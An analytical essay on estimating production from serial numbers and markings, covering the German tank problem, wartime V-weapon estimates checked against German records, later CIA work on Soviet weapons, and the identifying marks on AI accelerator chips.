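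The analysts later applied the method to guns, ammunition and motor vehicles. The vehicle industry was the most complicated, with almost 50 producers and more than 70 models. The analysts used about 4,000 sets of markings to estimate annual output for each model, and three-quarters of these sets again came from captured documents. Guns needed smaller samples because some had up to six numbered components.

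### The wheels of the Panther

Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, Allied army intelligence heard rumors that Germany was building Panther tanks in large numbers. The British and Americans had encountered only one, which had gone to England for examination along with another that the Russians had captured. The analysts concluded from the markings that the Russians' tank had probably left the factory in March 1943 and the other in February 1944. Ruggles and Brodie write that Allied troops captured the newer tank in Sicily, but the fighting there ended in August 1943, so the capture must have taken place elsewhere, probably on the Italian mainland.

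Two Panthers were far too few to estimate production from chassis numbers. But each Panther had dozens of wheels with rubber tires, every tire had a mold number, and the analysts already understood how German tire companies numbered their molds. All the wheel tires on the older tank came from one plant. Their mold numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared between three and eight times. If the plant had used a tenth mold, that mold's number would almost certainly have appeared on at least one of the tires, so the analysts concluded that the plant had only nine.

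The newer tank had tires from three companies. One company had supplied about twenty of them, and the highest mold number on those was 77. The gaps between the numbers averaged about three, so the analysts added three to 77 and estimated that the company had about 80 molds.

The analysts also worked out how far off the estimate of 80 molds could be. The company had at least 77 molds, so if it had skipped no numbers, the estimate was at most 4% too high. It could have been too low by more than that. If the company really had 88 molds, 10% more than the estimate, the chance that any one tire came from the first 77 would be 77/88, and the chance that all twenty did would be (77/88)^20, which is about 0.07, or one in fourteen. The analysts therefore put the chance that the estimate was less than 10% too low at 13 in 14. This calculation assumes that each mold was equally likely to have made any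 given tire, which is reasonable if the company was using all its molds at full capacity.

The analysts used the same method to estimate the other two companies' molds and then calculated tank production in two ways. First, they asked British wheel makers how many tires that many molds could produce, set aside a percentage for replacements, and divided the rest among new tanks. Second, they counted the wheel molds for the Mark III, IV and VI tanks, whose production they had already estimated from serial numbers, and applied the relationship between molds and tanks to the Panther. Both calculations gave about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records later showed that the factories had built 276 that month.

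The calculation was less precise than this match suggests. The analysts had to estimate a mold's daily output and the share of wheels that went to repairs, and either figure could easily have been wrong by more than 2%. They also had to assume that tank assembly used all the wheels the molds could supply. Both routes started from the same mold counts, so a mistake in the counts would have affected both.

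The number of wheels per tank is also uncertain. Ruggles and Brodie give the Panther eight axles with six wheels each, or 48 wheel tires, but other descriptions give it 32 road wheels. If the analysts did use 48 in the calculation from wheel capacity, using 32 would have raised their estimate from 270 tanks a month to about 405. The comparison with other tanks, which did not depend on the number of wheels in the same way, gave a result similar to 270, so the figure of 48 may be a mistake only in the later article.

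A rough figure was enough, because the army needed to know only whether the Panther would be rare or common in France. Production of 270 a month meant that Allied troops would meet many more Panthers than the army had expected.

### Identifying the makers behind the codes

Target planners also needed to know which factory had made what, and German security rules made this difficult. According to a 2012 article by Michael Heidler, who has catalogued about 9,300 of the German manufacturers' codes, the army began hiding its suppliers' names in the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles allowed only approved firms to make weapons. In April 1940, after its numerical codes had reached 999, the army switched to groups of up to three lower-case letters. It assigned most of these at random and kept the lists so secret that even German manufacturers did not know who their suppliers were. In 1944 the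 arms maker Mauser sent out a questionnaire to identify its suppliers, and not all of them replied.

Allied analysts worked out which firms the codes on German tanks stood for by comparing coded tanks with older ones that still carried the assembler's name, and looking for features that the firm had not changed. This worked because they did not need to find a pattern in the letters. Heidler is right that no calculation could have broken randomly assigned codes, but he is wrong that there is no proof the Allies tried to break them, since the work on tanks is such proof.

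The nameplates were the easiest place to start. Some firms made theirs of copper and others of plastic, steel or zinc, and each firm had its own style of lettering. Most kept the same plates when they switched from names to codes. Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed its name and trademark off the old plates and stamped "bqo" in their place. Other firms redesigned their plates but went on using bands of chassis numbers that the analysts had already linked to them.

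Inspectors' stamps also helped analysts identify a tank's assembler. Before the German army accepted a tank, an inspector at the factory tested it and stamped his personal number on it, and these numbers stayed the same when the firms' names disappeared. Analysts identified one or two assemblers from log books in which somebody had written the firm's name instead of its code. Even if a book was separated from its tank, the chassis number in it showed which band of numbers the firm was using.

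The same approach worked on a V-2 rocket that fell in Sweden before the attacks on England began. The Allies flew its remains to England, where analysts found more than 200 sets of markings but almost nothing to identify the manufacturers. The venturi, the opening for the rocket's jet, had a tiny stamp from inspector 109. The analysts' files listed the same stamp on some heavy artillery shells, which also had the maker's code "aux". The same maker's ammunition had several other inspectors' stamps, and some of these also appeared on goods made before the codes were introduced, next to the letter P and an asterisk. One product with this older mark was a special type of shell that only one German firm, Polte in Magdeburg, had made at the time. Inquiries after the war confirmed that Polte had made the venturi.

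Heidler also lists P as Polte's mark in the older system, but he shows that it could be misleading because the army sometimes hid an unapproved manufacturer by adding a number to an approved one's mark. Cartridges marked P131, for example, came from a different firm's plant in Berlin.

Ruggles and Brodie acknowledge that the analysts never identified some of the gun manufacturers behind the codes. The analysts could still estimate output because the Germans had left the serial numbers in place.

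### From the factory to the front

Tank chassis showed only the year of assembly, and some late in the war lacked even that, but many of the parts inside had more precise dates. If a tank captured in December 1944 contained parts that inspectors had approved between June and October, the factory had probably assembled it in November. Replacement parts could mislead analysts by making a tank look newer than it was.

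The analysts could measure the pipeline, the time goods take to pass from one stage of production to the next and then to the troops, by comparing the dates on the parts, the probable date of assembly and the date of capture. A long pipeline delays the effect of bombing on the army's supply. If finished tanks take three months to reach the front, an attack on the assembly plants will not reduce the supply of new tanks there for three months.

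Ammunition was the simplest case because each piece carried the exact day of its assembly. Intelligence reports and prisoners suggested that the Germans were running short, which would have made ammunition factories attractive targets. In a real shortage, fresh ammunition should have gone straight from the factory to the guns, so captured stocks would have had recent dates. The dates on all but a few types were old enough to show that the Germans had ample stocks. Transport problems in particular areas had caused the shortages that prisoners described, and the Allies decided not to target ammunition.

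V-2 rockets had no assembly dates, so the analysts placed each rocket's assembly between the latest date on its parts and the day it landed. The Germans numbered the rockets fired at England and Belgium in one continuous series and marked the number on several components, so an analyst had a good chance of finding it in the wreckage. The first estimate used only seven rockets, and the fullest study used only 25. Each study appeared about two weeks after the period of production it covered.

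The V-1 flying bomb was harder to analyze because the serial numbers on finished bombs followed a system too complicated for the analysts to work out from the wreckage they had. They instead used the serial numbers on components such as fuel controls, which reflected the output of finished bombs only while assembly plants used components as fast as suppliers made them.

The enemy could also examine captured Allied equipment in this way. History Commons reproduces part of an undated wartime paper on what would happen if the enemy captured a few Allied instruments of several types. According to the paper, the loss would do little harm if the enemy already had something comparable and the instruments had no serial numbers. If they did have serial numbers, even one or two captured examples would give the enemy some idea of when the Allies had made them and how many there were.

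## The wartime estimates compared with German records

After Germany surrendered in 1945, the Allies obtained production statistics from Albert Speer's armaments ministry. In the second half of their article, Ruggles and Brodie checked the serial-number estimates against these records. One chart plots the estimates for single models and years, covering seven kinds of equipment, against the German figures. They judged that more than 90% of the errors were too small to undermine the analysis. They left multi-year totals off the chart because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel when added together, which would have made the method look more accurate than it was.

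The article does not specify how large an error would have to be to matter. It gives about two dozen numerical comparisons, and in about three-quarters of them the estimate is within roughly 20% of the German figure.

### Tanks

The best-known comparison covers monthly tank output on three dates:

| Date | Estimate from serial numbers | Other Allied intelligence | German records | Error of the serial-number estimate |
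|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | −4% |

The intelligence figures come from Munitions Record No. 24, which gave the combined view of the American and British agencies. They were between four and a half and eight times too high. The serial-number estimates were far closer, but the one for June 1940 was still 39% too high, and Ruggles and Brodie do not explain why. Tank chassis carried only the year of assembly, so the analysts may have had trouble dividing a year's output among its months. They also underestimated the growth in production, which nearly doubles in their figures between June 1940 and August 1942 but nearly triples in the German records.

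The comparison is a little unfair to the other agencies. Munitions Record No. 24 is dated 10 August 1942, so its figure for that month must have been a forecast or a rough current rate. The serial-number estimate came later and drew on captured papers that nobody had that summer. But when the first tank report came out, the other agencies still believed that Germany had built about 18,000 tanks in 1942, while the report's figure was 3,400. Ruggles and Brodie do not print the German total for that year. If August was a typical month, the total was about 4,100, which would make the report's figure about 17% too low and the other agencies' figure more than four times the true total. Ruggles and Brodie blame the overestimate on Nazi propaganda, which had turned the quick victories in Poland and France into a myth of German invincibility.

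The analysts also estimated each factory's share of production fairly accurately. For the Panther in 1944, they estimated that MAN of Nuremberg built 40% of the tanks, Daimler-Benz 29% and MNH of Hanover 28%. The actual shares were 35%, 31% and 31%.

### The claim of a one-tank error

Popular accounts often make the tank estimate sound almost perfect. In the most common version, serial numbers gave an average of 246 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942, other intelligence gave 1,400, and German records later showed 245. This version dates back at least to a July 2006 newspaper column.

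Ruggles and Brodie give no such average, but it can be calculated from their three rows. The serial-number estimates average 246.7, the German figures exactly 245 and the intelligence figures 1,367. Whoever first published the claim almost certainly averaged these rows and presented the result as the average for the whole period. Three dates are a weak basis for an average over 28 months, and the table does not extend to September 1942. The article itself may have contributed to the confusion, because it introduces the figures as average monthly production for 1940–42 but labels each row with a single month.

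The two averages are close because the errors nearly cancel out. The estimates for the three dates were 47 tanks too high, 27 too low and 15 too low, a net excess of only 5. The average error for a single date was about 30 tanks.

In a second version, the analysts estimated 255 tanks a month and the true figure was 256. This version appears in a blog post, *how allied mathletes helped win war* (2010), which credits the website of *Wired* magazine, and in Lewis's *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them*, which does not name a source for the figures. Lewis gives the same period and the same rival figure of 1,400 as the first version, and both versions cite German records, so at least one of them gives the wrong German output. The numbers 255 and 256 do not follow from the 1947 table. They may be a copying error, since changing the middle digit of 246 and 245 from 4 to 5 gives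 256 and 255, but the estimate and the true figure would also have had to be swapped.

Scientific American prints the three rows instead of an average, so its readers can see the error for June 1940. But it credits the success to the textbook formula, which on its own does not account for the unused chassis numbers. The agreement with the German records is therefore evidence that the analysts understood the numbering system, and much weaker evidence for the formula.

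### Tires, vehicles and guns

For most other products, the estimates were about as accurate as for tanks in 1941 and 1942:

| Product | Period | Estimate | German records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and car tires, per month | early 1943 | 147,000 | 159,700 | −8% |
| Aircraft tires, per month | early 1943 | 28,500 | 26,400 | +8% |
| Light trucks | 1942 | 16,500 | 14,436 | +14% |
| Medium trucks | 1942 | 62,300 | 53,439 | +17% |
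| Heavy trucks | 1942 | 18,500 | 11,952 | +55% |
| Half-tracks | 1941–44 | 48,900 | 52,691 | −7% |
| 75 mm anti-tank gun (Pak 40) | 1942 | 2,200 | 2,112 | +4% |
| 75 mm tank gun (KwK 40) | 1944 | 3,300 | 3,360 | −2% |
| 75 mm Panther gun (KwK 42) | 1944 | 3,350 | 4,210 | −20% |

Serial-number analysis improved Allied estimates most for tires. Other methods had put German output at 900,000 to 1,200,000 tires a month, roughly five to six times the true figure of 186,100. A planner who accepted those figures would have greatly overestimated Germany's need for rubber.

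The tire estimates in the table come from the July 1944 report. If its large sample covered the firms and years fairly evenly, chance alone would produce an error of only a percent or two in a quarter's total, so the 8% errors probably have other causes. One is that the estimates are averages for January to March 1943, while the German figures are averages for the whole year. Ruggles and Brodie accepted this comparison because production was steady in 1943. The estimates for individual firms were less accurate than the totals and tended to be slightly too high, probably because the firms' bands of numbers also included motorcycle tires. Ruggles and Brodie do not explain how this fits with an industry total that was 6% too low.

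Trucks were the main exception to the good results in this group. The estimates exceeded the Speer Ministry figures for all three sizes, and by 22% overall. But when Ruggles and Brodie compared estimates for some individual plants with the plants' own records, almost none were too high. They therefore suggested that the ministry had counted only trucks that went directly to military use. If so, about 17,500 trucks went elsewhere in 1942, including more than a third of the heavy ones but only about one in seven of the others. That is possible, but they had no separate count of civilian trucks to confirm it, and they did not publish the plant records. Even if the estimates were wrong by the full 22%, they were much closer than the previous Allied figure of about 200,000 trucks a year, which was two and a half times the ministry's total.

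The yearly estimates for half-tracks, which have wheels at the front and tracks at the back, were about 7% too low for 1941, 6% too low for 1942, almost exact for 1943 and 15% too low for 1944. The analysts issued this report in March 1945, and vehicles from the last months of 1944 had probably had little time to reach the front and be captured by the Allies. The same delay might explain why the 1944 estimate for the Panther's gun was 20% too low. But it cannot be the only factor, because the 1944 estimate for the other tank gun was only 2% too low.

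### Assault guns

Ruggles and Brodie observe that every large error on their chart was an underestimate, as would be expected if the sample was missing some types or series. But the heavy trucks are hard to reconcile with that observation, and the chart leaves out flying bombs, for which one estimate was about three times too high.

The largest underestimates in the tank work were for assault guns, which were guns mounted on a tank chassis, usually without a turret. The estimates were 18% too low for 1940 and 1941, 71% too low for 1942, and 62% too low for 1943. Germany built over 3,000 assault guns in 1943, so the estimate for that year was roughly 2,000 too low.

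The analysts had no markings for many types of assault gun because Allied field teams paid more attention to tanks. One collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy." No formula can estimate the output of a type that never appears in the sample. The analysts did not persuade the collectors to change their priorities before the war ended.

The analysts were also estimating gun production from the guns' own serial numbers, and those figures implied many more assault guns than the chassis numbers did. Ruggles and Brodie write that the analysts knew their assault gun estimates were doubtful but did not adopt the gun figures, which were the right ones. Ruggles and Brodie do not say why.

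### Flying bombs

No reliable official figure exists for production of the V-1 flying bomb, because the ministry's statistics disagreed badly even with partial reports from the assembly plants. Documents and interviews suggested that Germany had made about 12,000 bombs by the time it launched the first one against England in June 1944. The analysts had estimated 13,000 from the serial numbers on components, about 8% more.

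Their estimate for June and July 1944 was much worse. They calculated that Germany had produced 18,000 bombs in the two months, but the true number was probably no more than 6,000. The assembly plants had run short of sheet metal, and Ruggles and Brodie believe the plants never finished more than 3,000 bombs a month. The component makers kept producing at the old pace, so the serial numbers on their parts kept rising although bomb output did not.

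The shortage of sheet metal may not explain the whole error. The Germans had planned for a peak of 6,000 bombs a month, but 18,000 in two months is 9,000 a month. Either the component makers were producing well ahead of the plan, perhaps to build up spares, or the analysts also overestimated the number of components.

The Allies knew during the war that something was wrong, because the estimates did not fit the rate at which bombs were being launched, but they could not find a satisfactory explanation. Ruggles and Brodie argue that the component makers would eventually have cut their output, which would have revealed the error, but V-1 production lasted only about three months after the shortage began.

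The Panther estimate from wheel molds also depended on assembly keeping pace with the supply of parts, and it came close to the German figure. A few months later, the V-1 analysts used similar evidence and were wrong by a factor of three. They could not have determined from the markings whether assembly was keeping pace, because stored parts are numbered the same way as parts used in finished weapons.

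### Rockets

The V-2 rocket gave the analysts both their worst underestimate among the missiles and their closest matches:

| Period of production | Estimate | German records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 September 1944 | at least 670 | 1,900 | −65% |
| 15 September to 29 October 1944 | 1,030 | 900 | +14% |
| 29 October to 24 November 1944 | 700 | 600 | +17% |
| 24 November 1944 to 16 January 1945 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
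| 16 January to 15 February 1945 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The first report missed 1,230 rockets. Ruggles and Brodie explain that the Germans had used a large number of early rockets in tests and had numbered them in a different series from the ones they fired at England and Belgium, so the analysts could not have discovered the second series from wreckage in those countries. Ruggles and Brodie do not say how many test rockets there were, so readers cannot check whether those rockets account for the whole shortfall. The error did less harm than its size suggests, because the analysts had described 670 as a minimum and rockets already used up in tests were no threat to London.

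For the other four periods together, the estimates add up to 3,530 rockets and the German figures to 3,300, a difference of 7%. The two exact matches only show that the estimates were within about fifty rockets of the true numbers, because the German figures appear to be rounded to the nearest hundred. The matches were probably also partly luck. In a series that had reached about 4,200, neighboring numbers would be about 160 apart on average even in the largest sample, of 25 rockets, so an estimate for a single month could easily be off by a hundred rockets or more.

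### How reliable the check is

The German statistics had flaws too. In August 1945 John Selwyn of the British Foreign Office questioned Rolf Wagenführ, who had run the statistical section of the ministry's planning office since 1943. Selwyn reported in *Interrogation of Dr. Rolf Wagenführ* that the Germans had kept several sets of figures. One covered about 300 items of war production, including guns, tanks and U-boats. Another came from the industrial associations and had serious defects. From 1939 a rule stopped firms from moving between industry groups, and officials could not relate the production figures to specific articles. Selwyn cautioned that Wagenführ had rarely worked with the raw returns, so much of what he said was opinion.

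Ruggles and Brodie do not say which set of statistics each of their figures came from. The armaments set would have been the natural source for tanks and guns. The sources for tires and trucks are less clear, and trucks are the product whose official total Ruggles and Brodie doubted. The ministry must have taken its tank figures for 1940 and 1941 from older records, since Speer did not become minister until 1942.

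Still, the ministry and the Allied analysts produced their figures independently. If the German figures for half-tracks had been badly wrong, an estimate from captured markings would have been unlikely to come within 7% of them. The agreement on tanks in 1941 and 1942 and on two of the three types of gun also supports the records. This argument does not apply to the V-1, because the only evidence of its true output was a mixture of documents, interviews and beliefs about the supply of sheet metal.

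Ruggles had helped make the estimates that he and Brodie were assessing, which is a further reason for caution. They chose which results to publish in detail and wrote that they would not review the accuracy of the estimates completely. For tanks, they printed only three monthly figures, although the analysts had estimated annual production by type for 1939 to 1942. For guns, they printed results for three types. A reader cannot tell how typical these results were, and the chart, which covers far more estimates, does not name the models or the years.

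They do not seem to have hidden the failures, however. They published the 71% error for assault guns and admitted that better figures had been available in the same office. They also reported the tripled V-1 estimate, which was not in the chart and would have been easy to leave out because there was no official total.

The serial-number method looks especially good next to the rival estimates, which were several times too high for tanks and tires. Even a method that was 50% wrong about either product would have given the Allies a much better picture of German industry than they had. The difference between 175,500 and 186,100 tires a month was unimportant for choosing bombing targets.

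## Estimates from serial numbers and date marks since 1945

Ruggles and Brodie could check their work because the Allies obtained Germany's production statistics after defeating it. Later analysts rarely had such statistics. In the best-documented work outside the London program, American analysts studied Soviet weapons and had no Soviet totals to compare with their own.

### An American estimate built on German files

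During the war, German intelligence studied the factory marks on captured Soviet equipment, as the Allies did with German equipment. After 1945 the German army's intelligence files passed to the United States, and the CIA's *The Tank and Assault Gun Industry of the USSR* (1953) relied on them heavily. According to the files, the Soviets produced 7,400 tanks in 1941, then 14,550 tanks and assault guns in 1942, 22,850 in 1943 and 24,200 in 1944. The Germans had used three methods to estimate production rates, but the CIA blacked out the description of them before releasing the report, so it is unclear whether they included the study of factory marks.

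The CIA compared these figures with Stalin's 1946 statement that the tank industry had produced an average of 30,000 tanks, mechanized vehicles and armored cars a year over the last three years of the war, or 90,000 in all. The German figures, plus the CIA's own calculation for most of 1945, came to about 65,000 tanks and assault guns. The remaining 25,000 agreed with German records of Soviet armored cars and similar vehicles. The check is weak because both counts came largely from the same German files, and Stalin's statement did not cover 1941 or 1942.

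For the postwar years, the CIA did not use serial numbers in any part of the calculation it has released. It multiplied the wartime speed of each assembly line by the number of lines still making tanks. At the railroad car plant in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals, a tank took 97 hours to go through final assembly and acceptance. The CIA estimated, partly from the floor space, that each line held 28 tanks. A line would then finish a tank about every three and a half hours, or seven a day. The plant had three lines during the war, and the German figure for its best sustained output was 21 tanks a day. Two lines switched to railroad cars in 1945, so the CIA assumed the plant had made seven tanks a day since then, apart from some interruptions.

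That is correct only if the last line kept running day and night at its wartime speed. The CIA had very little direct information about the tank plants for 1950 and 1951, and it argued that a planned economy short of machinery would not let a tank line stand idle. It admitted that it could not state a range of error, but it still gave exact output figures of 8,116 tanks and assault guns for 1946 and 10,950 for 1951. It also used its output figures to calculate that the industry had consumed 16% of the country's molybdenum in 1951. If the tank figure was too high, that percentage was too high by the same proportion.

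Other sources could not correct the estimate. After the war, the Soviets took wrecked vehicles to whichever metalworks had a suitable crane, and prisoners of war who saw the vehicles there reported almost every one of these metalworks as a tank plant.

### Markings from the Korean War

The Korean War gave American analysts their first large supply of Soviet weapons, and they resumed studying weapon markings. *USSR 0400*, an intelligence file of the American Far East Command in Tokyo, includes a numbered series of reports on markings. One, dated 14 January 1951, covers the markings and serial numbers on Russian vehicles in Korea, and another, from three weeks later, covers the serial numbers on Soviet artillery.

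The work soon became more systematic. The titles in Far East Command's *350.09* (1952) include machine-tabulated data on small-arms markings, a guide to collecting marks from chemical warfare equipment, and camera kits for photographing marks. One paper is about Korean civilians scrapping Russian armored vehicles, which could have destroyed marks before anyone copied them.

Some of this work did produce output figures. Sinkov, a National Security Agency official, described the air force's many studies of captured equipment in *Soviet Science and Technology*, a paper he wrote in 1954–55 while studying at the National War College. The studies dealt mainly with materials, design and performance, but some also gave the quantity made and the location of the plant. Sinkov did not print the quantities. He warned that the samples were small and that the equipment could be several years old and so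 might not reflect current production.

The Americans wanted recent equipment badly enough to offer $100,000 to any pilot who would deliver a MiG-15 fighter. They could learn a great deal about Soviet engineering from one aircraft, but very little about output, because it would give them only one serial number.

### Observations and indicated production

The CIA's tables in *Production of Soviet Land Combat Equipment (Sanitized) 1944-1962* list the number of "observations" and the "indicated production" for each weapon, factory and year. The tables do not define an observation. It was probably a serial number or date mark copied from a weapon or its papers, because someone who merely saw a T-34/85 tank go by could not have known which plant had built it, or when.

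The figures also look like the product of serial-number analysis. These are the entries for two guns made at Plant No. 235, apparently beginning in 1944 for the first gun and 1945 for the second:

| Gun | Observations, year by year | Indicated production, year by year |
|---|---|---|
| 76 mm divisional gun | 62, 211, 0, 0, 8 | 10,236; 7,292; 1,844; 1,844; 4,115 |
| 57 mm anti-tank gun | 0, 13, 0, 9 | 1,014; 1,014; 610; 610 |

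The analysts had no observations of the 76 mm gun for 1946 or 1947 and gave both years the same output. This is what they would have done with a continuous series of numbers. If they knew roughly where the numbers stood at the end of 1945 and at the beginning of 1948, they could calculate that the plant had made 3,688 guns in between, but not how many it had made each year, so they would have split the total in half. The estimates for the anti-tank gun show the same pattern twice. A count of guns seen in the field could not have produced an estimate for a year from which the analysts had seen no guns.

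For the T-54, the main Soviet medium tank of the 1950s, the analysts seem to have worked with monthly rates. All eleven of their annual figures for individual plants are multiples of twelve. From about 150 observations, they estimated totals of 1,068, 1,632, 2,700, 1,548, 1,272 and 876 tanks for six successive years, or 9,096 in all. For the older T-34/85, they used well over 1,000 observations to estimate production of 10,946 tanks in 1944, 12,327 in 1945 and 2,358 in 1946.

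These results cast doubt on the 1953 report. Seven tanks a day at Nizhny Tagil would be about 2,550 a year, but the largest later estimate of annual T-54 production there is 1,368. The two estimates may refer to different years, and the plant could have slowed down between them. But if the later figure is roughly right for the early 1950s, the assumption that the line always ran at full speed was badly wrong. The country-wide totals can't be compared, because the later production tables leave out heavy tanks and most assault guns.

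Neither document contains a check against Soviet records. The later figures have a better basis because they came from individual weapons rather than an assumption about how intensively a factory was operating. Their accuracy still depends on whether the analysts understood the Soviet numbering, and the CIA did not publish the serial numbers.

### Why the method stopped working on Soviet weapons

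By the 1960s the CIA had lost confidence in its estimates of Soviet land weapons. In CIA's *A Study of the Soviet Ground Forces* (1965), a joint panel with the Defense Intelligence Agency told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that, except for a few items it did not name, the evidence was too thin to establish how many weapons the Soviet army had or how fast factories were making them. For the other weapons, the panel considered any calculated total to be only one of many widely different and equally likely possibilities. The production tables were probably an appendix to this report, since the list of sources and dates that comes with them matches one the panel described.

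The panel had firm evidence that the Soviets had mass-produced about 60 models of weapons and vehicles since the war, and it thought the true number might be 80. Analysts could usually date the start of a model's mass production to within one or two years and the end to within two or three, but they had no way to derive quantities from these dates.

Part of the explanation is that analysts had much less evidence to work with. The London analysts had taken most of their tank numbers from captured papers. The CIA panel had a captured secret version of the Soviet economic plan for 1940, but in its roughly 750 pages the panel found only two statements with even a superficial bearing on the value of arms production. Classified Soviet military writings from the early 1960s did not reveal the output of any major weapon either.

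Western observers could still watch the Soviet troops stationed in East Germany, but those troops were a poor sample of the whole army. The Soviets sent them new models gradually and exported some models to other countries before the units in Germany had a full set. The panel had information that units near the border did not receive new equipment at all. One of its examples for 1962 was the BTR-50p, an armored personnel carrier that had entered production in 1954. The panel estimated that the troops in Germany needed more than 3,000 but could identify only 200. Soviet factories might have made very few, or made thousands and sent them elsewhere. Even the counts of equipment in Germany could be off by 10 to 40 percent.

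New models could also stay out of sight for years. According to a Soviet document, the T-62 tank became available in 1961. Western observers first saw it in East Germany in 1963 and in the Soviet Union only in late 1964. An analyst who collected tank numbers in Germany in 1962 could have estimated the number of older tanks well but would have had no T-62s to count.

The panel put its main hope in photographs from the KH-7 reconnaissance satellite. These could show plants, storage sites and rows of vehicles, although the average picture was not sharp enough to tell one model from another. Satellite photography also did not require captured weapons, and after Korea the United States no longer had a battlefield that supplied Soviet weapons in large numbers.

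### The Merkava and the Commodore 64

Accounts of the German tank problem often include a story that in the 1980s Israel let some Americans see the production line for its Merkava tank. The number of tanks built was secret, but each tank carried a serial number, from which the visitors could have estimated the total. The story includes no serial numbers, estimate or true total, so it can't be used to judge the method's accuracy.

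The visitors would also have had an easier task than the wartime analysts. A tank on the assembly line is among the newest, so if the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, its number is nearly the total built, and the visitors would not have needed to add an average gap. A second visit a year later would have given the annual output by subtraction.

The Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, is a closer parallel to AI accelerators, because in both cases analysts have to get serial numbers from buyers. Someone applied the tank formula to Commodore 64 serial numbers and estimated that the company had built about 12.5 million. That agrees with the lowest of the other estimates, but agreement with another estimate is weaker evidence than a match with Commodore's production records would be.

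Chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between this estimate and the higher ones, since an estimate from even twenty random serial numbers is typically off by only about 5%. Either the higher estimates are wrong, or one of the method's assumptions failed. For instance, computers that survive in collections may not be typical of those the company sold, and if late models are scarce among them, the estimate would be too low. An overlooked second series of numbers would also make it too low.

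## The identifying marks on AI accelerators

German tank makers and Commodore marked their products with numbers that rose with output. An AI accelerator has many more marks, because the chip factory, packaging plant, board assembler and server maker can each add their own, but most of these marks are not running counts of units.

Some marks are the same on every copy of a product, like a book's title, while others differ from one copy to the next, like the number a library writes inside its copy. Only marks that differ can show how many copies exist.

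### Lettering on the die

A fab prints a circuit onto a wafer by shining light through masks, which are plates that hold the pattern. Designers usually include some lettering in the pattern, such as a part name and a revision number. Since the fab uses the same masks for many wafers, every die of a given design has the same lettering, so it can't be used to estimate how many dies were made.

Reading the lettering requires a laboratory that can open the package and photograph the die under a microscope. TechInsights is a company that takes products apart and sells reports on them. Its *Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin AI SoC Digital Floorplan Analysis*, on a processor for robots, includes die markings, package X-rays and photographs of the circuit. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process*, also from TechInsights, does the same for a Huawei phone processor and takes part of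 its title from the chip's lettering.

The lettering helps an analyst sort chips by design, but it cannot distinguish two products that use the same die, such as Nvidia's H100 and H800. The H800, which Nvidia sold in China, had slower links between accelerators. Software can read a similar design code, which is also the same on every unit. envytools' *GPU chips*, a reference by programmers who reverse-engineered Nvidia's hardware, describes an 8-bit "GPU id" and explains that cards with the same id have chips with practically the same features.

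Each wafer also has its own code, usually near the edge, and the industry association SEMI publishes standard formats for it. The code helps the fab follow the wafer from machine to machine. Outsiders can't use it, because it doesn't stay with the dies after the packaging plant cuts up the wafer. To trace a finished die to its wafer, the manufacturer has to store the wafer's identity in the die itself.

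### The fused identifier

Many processors store an identifying number in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently, usually during testing. This number can be different for every die.

The clearest public description of one concerns Nvidia's Tegra processors, which were designed for tablets and other small devices. Ryhel (2023), a contributor to the startup software U-Boot, published code that reads the fuses of several Tegra models and combines them into a 64-bit number. The file is partly Nvidia's own work, and a comment in it lists the contents:

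| Field | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 4 | Tegra model |
| Vendor | 4 | Vendor code |
| Fab | 6 | Factory that made the wafer |
| Lot | 26 | Five-character lot code |
| Wafer | 6 | Wafer number |
| X | 9 | Horizontal position on the wafer |
| Y | 9 | Vertical position on the wafer |

Nvidia's Linux driver names the same fuses for "Tegra30 and later".

The number identifies the lot, wafer and position on the wafer that a die came from, but not how many other dies exist. In a collection of these numbers, the positions would show how many dies the fab fits on a wafer, and the wafer numbers would show roughly how many wafers it puts in a lot. The number of lots is harder to estimate. Five letters or digits allow about 60 million lot codes, and it is unclear from the comment whether the fab assigns them in order or shares one series among all its customers. However, if many sampled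 dies came from the same few lots, an analyst could infer that there were not many lots, which is the reasoning behind capture-recapture.

Nvidia has not published a comparable description for its data-center accelerators, and its newer chips for cars give software less information. According to Nvidia's *System ECID Information*, programs can read a 512-bit fused identifier (ECID) if the system's configuration allows it. The function that returns it has "HashedECID" in its name. Hashing scrambles a number so that the original is hard to recover, and it would give two neighboring dies completely different values. Nvidia's *NvSys Structure Changes* gives "improved security" as the reason for the 512-bit length.

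If the values are hashed, an analyst could tell when the same die appears twice but could not learn its lot, wafer or position. The analyst would also have to avoid double-counting two-die packages such as Blackwell, which could have two fused identifiers.

### Text on the package

Anyone who removes the cooler from an accelerator can read the text on top of the package. Nvidia's graphics chips usually have three lines. One has the country and a date code, another has a lot code, and the last has the name of the chip, such as AD102-300-A1 on the RTX 4090 gaming card.

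Nvidia does not publish a key to this text, so the usual reading comes from hobbyists. They read the four-digit date code as a year and a week, so 2340 would be the fortieth week of 2023. They read AD102 as the die design, 300 as the product version and A1 as the revision. The date readings are easy to check roughly, because a chip cannot be newer than the card it came on. The meaning of the lot code is less certain, since it could refer to a batch of wafers or of packages.

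All packages in a batch have the same date code and lot code, so these codes do not go up by one with each package. Twenty different lot codes would show that at least twenty lots existed, but an analyst would need to know the lot size to estimate the number of chips. Many packages also have a small square barcode that may identify the individual unit, but Nvidia does not publish what these barcodes contain.

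The date on the package can be months older than the finished server. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) describe the H100's supply chain in *Nvidia's Ramp*. Nvidia sends the finished packages from TSMC to Foxconn, which builds them into modules. Wistron then mounts eight modules and four switch chips on a baseboard, and a server maker builds the server around it. In their deliberately exaggerated example, Nvidia places an order in March and ships the baseboards in July, and a cloud company can first rent out the servers in November.

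### Serial numbers on boards

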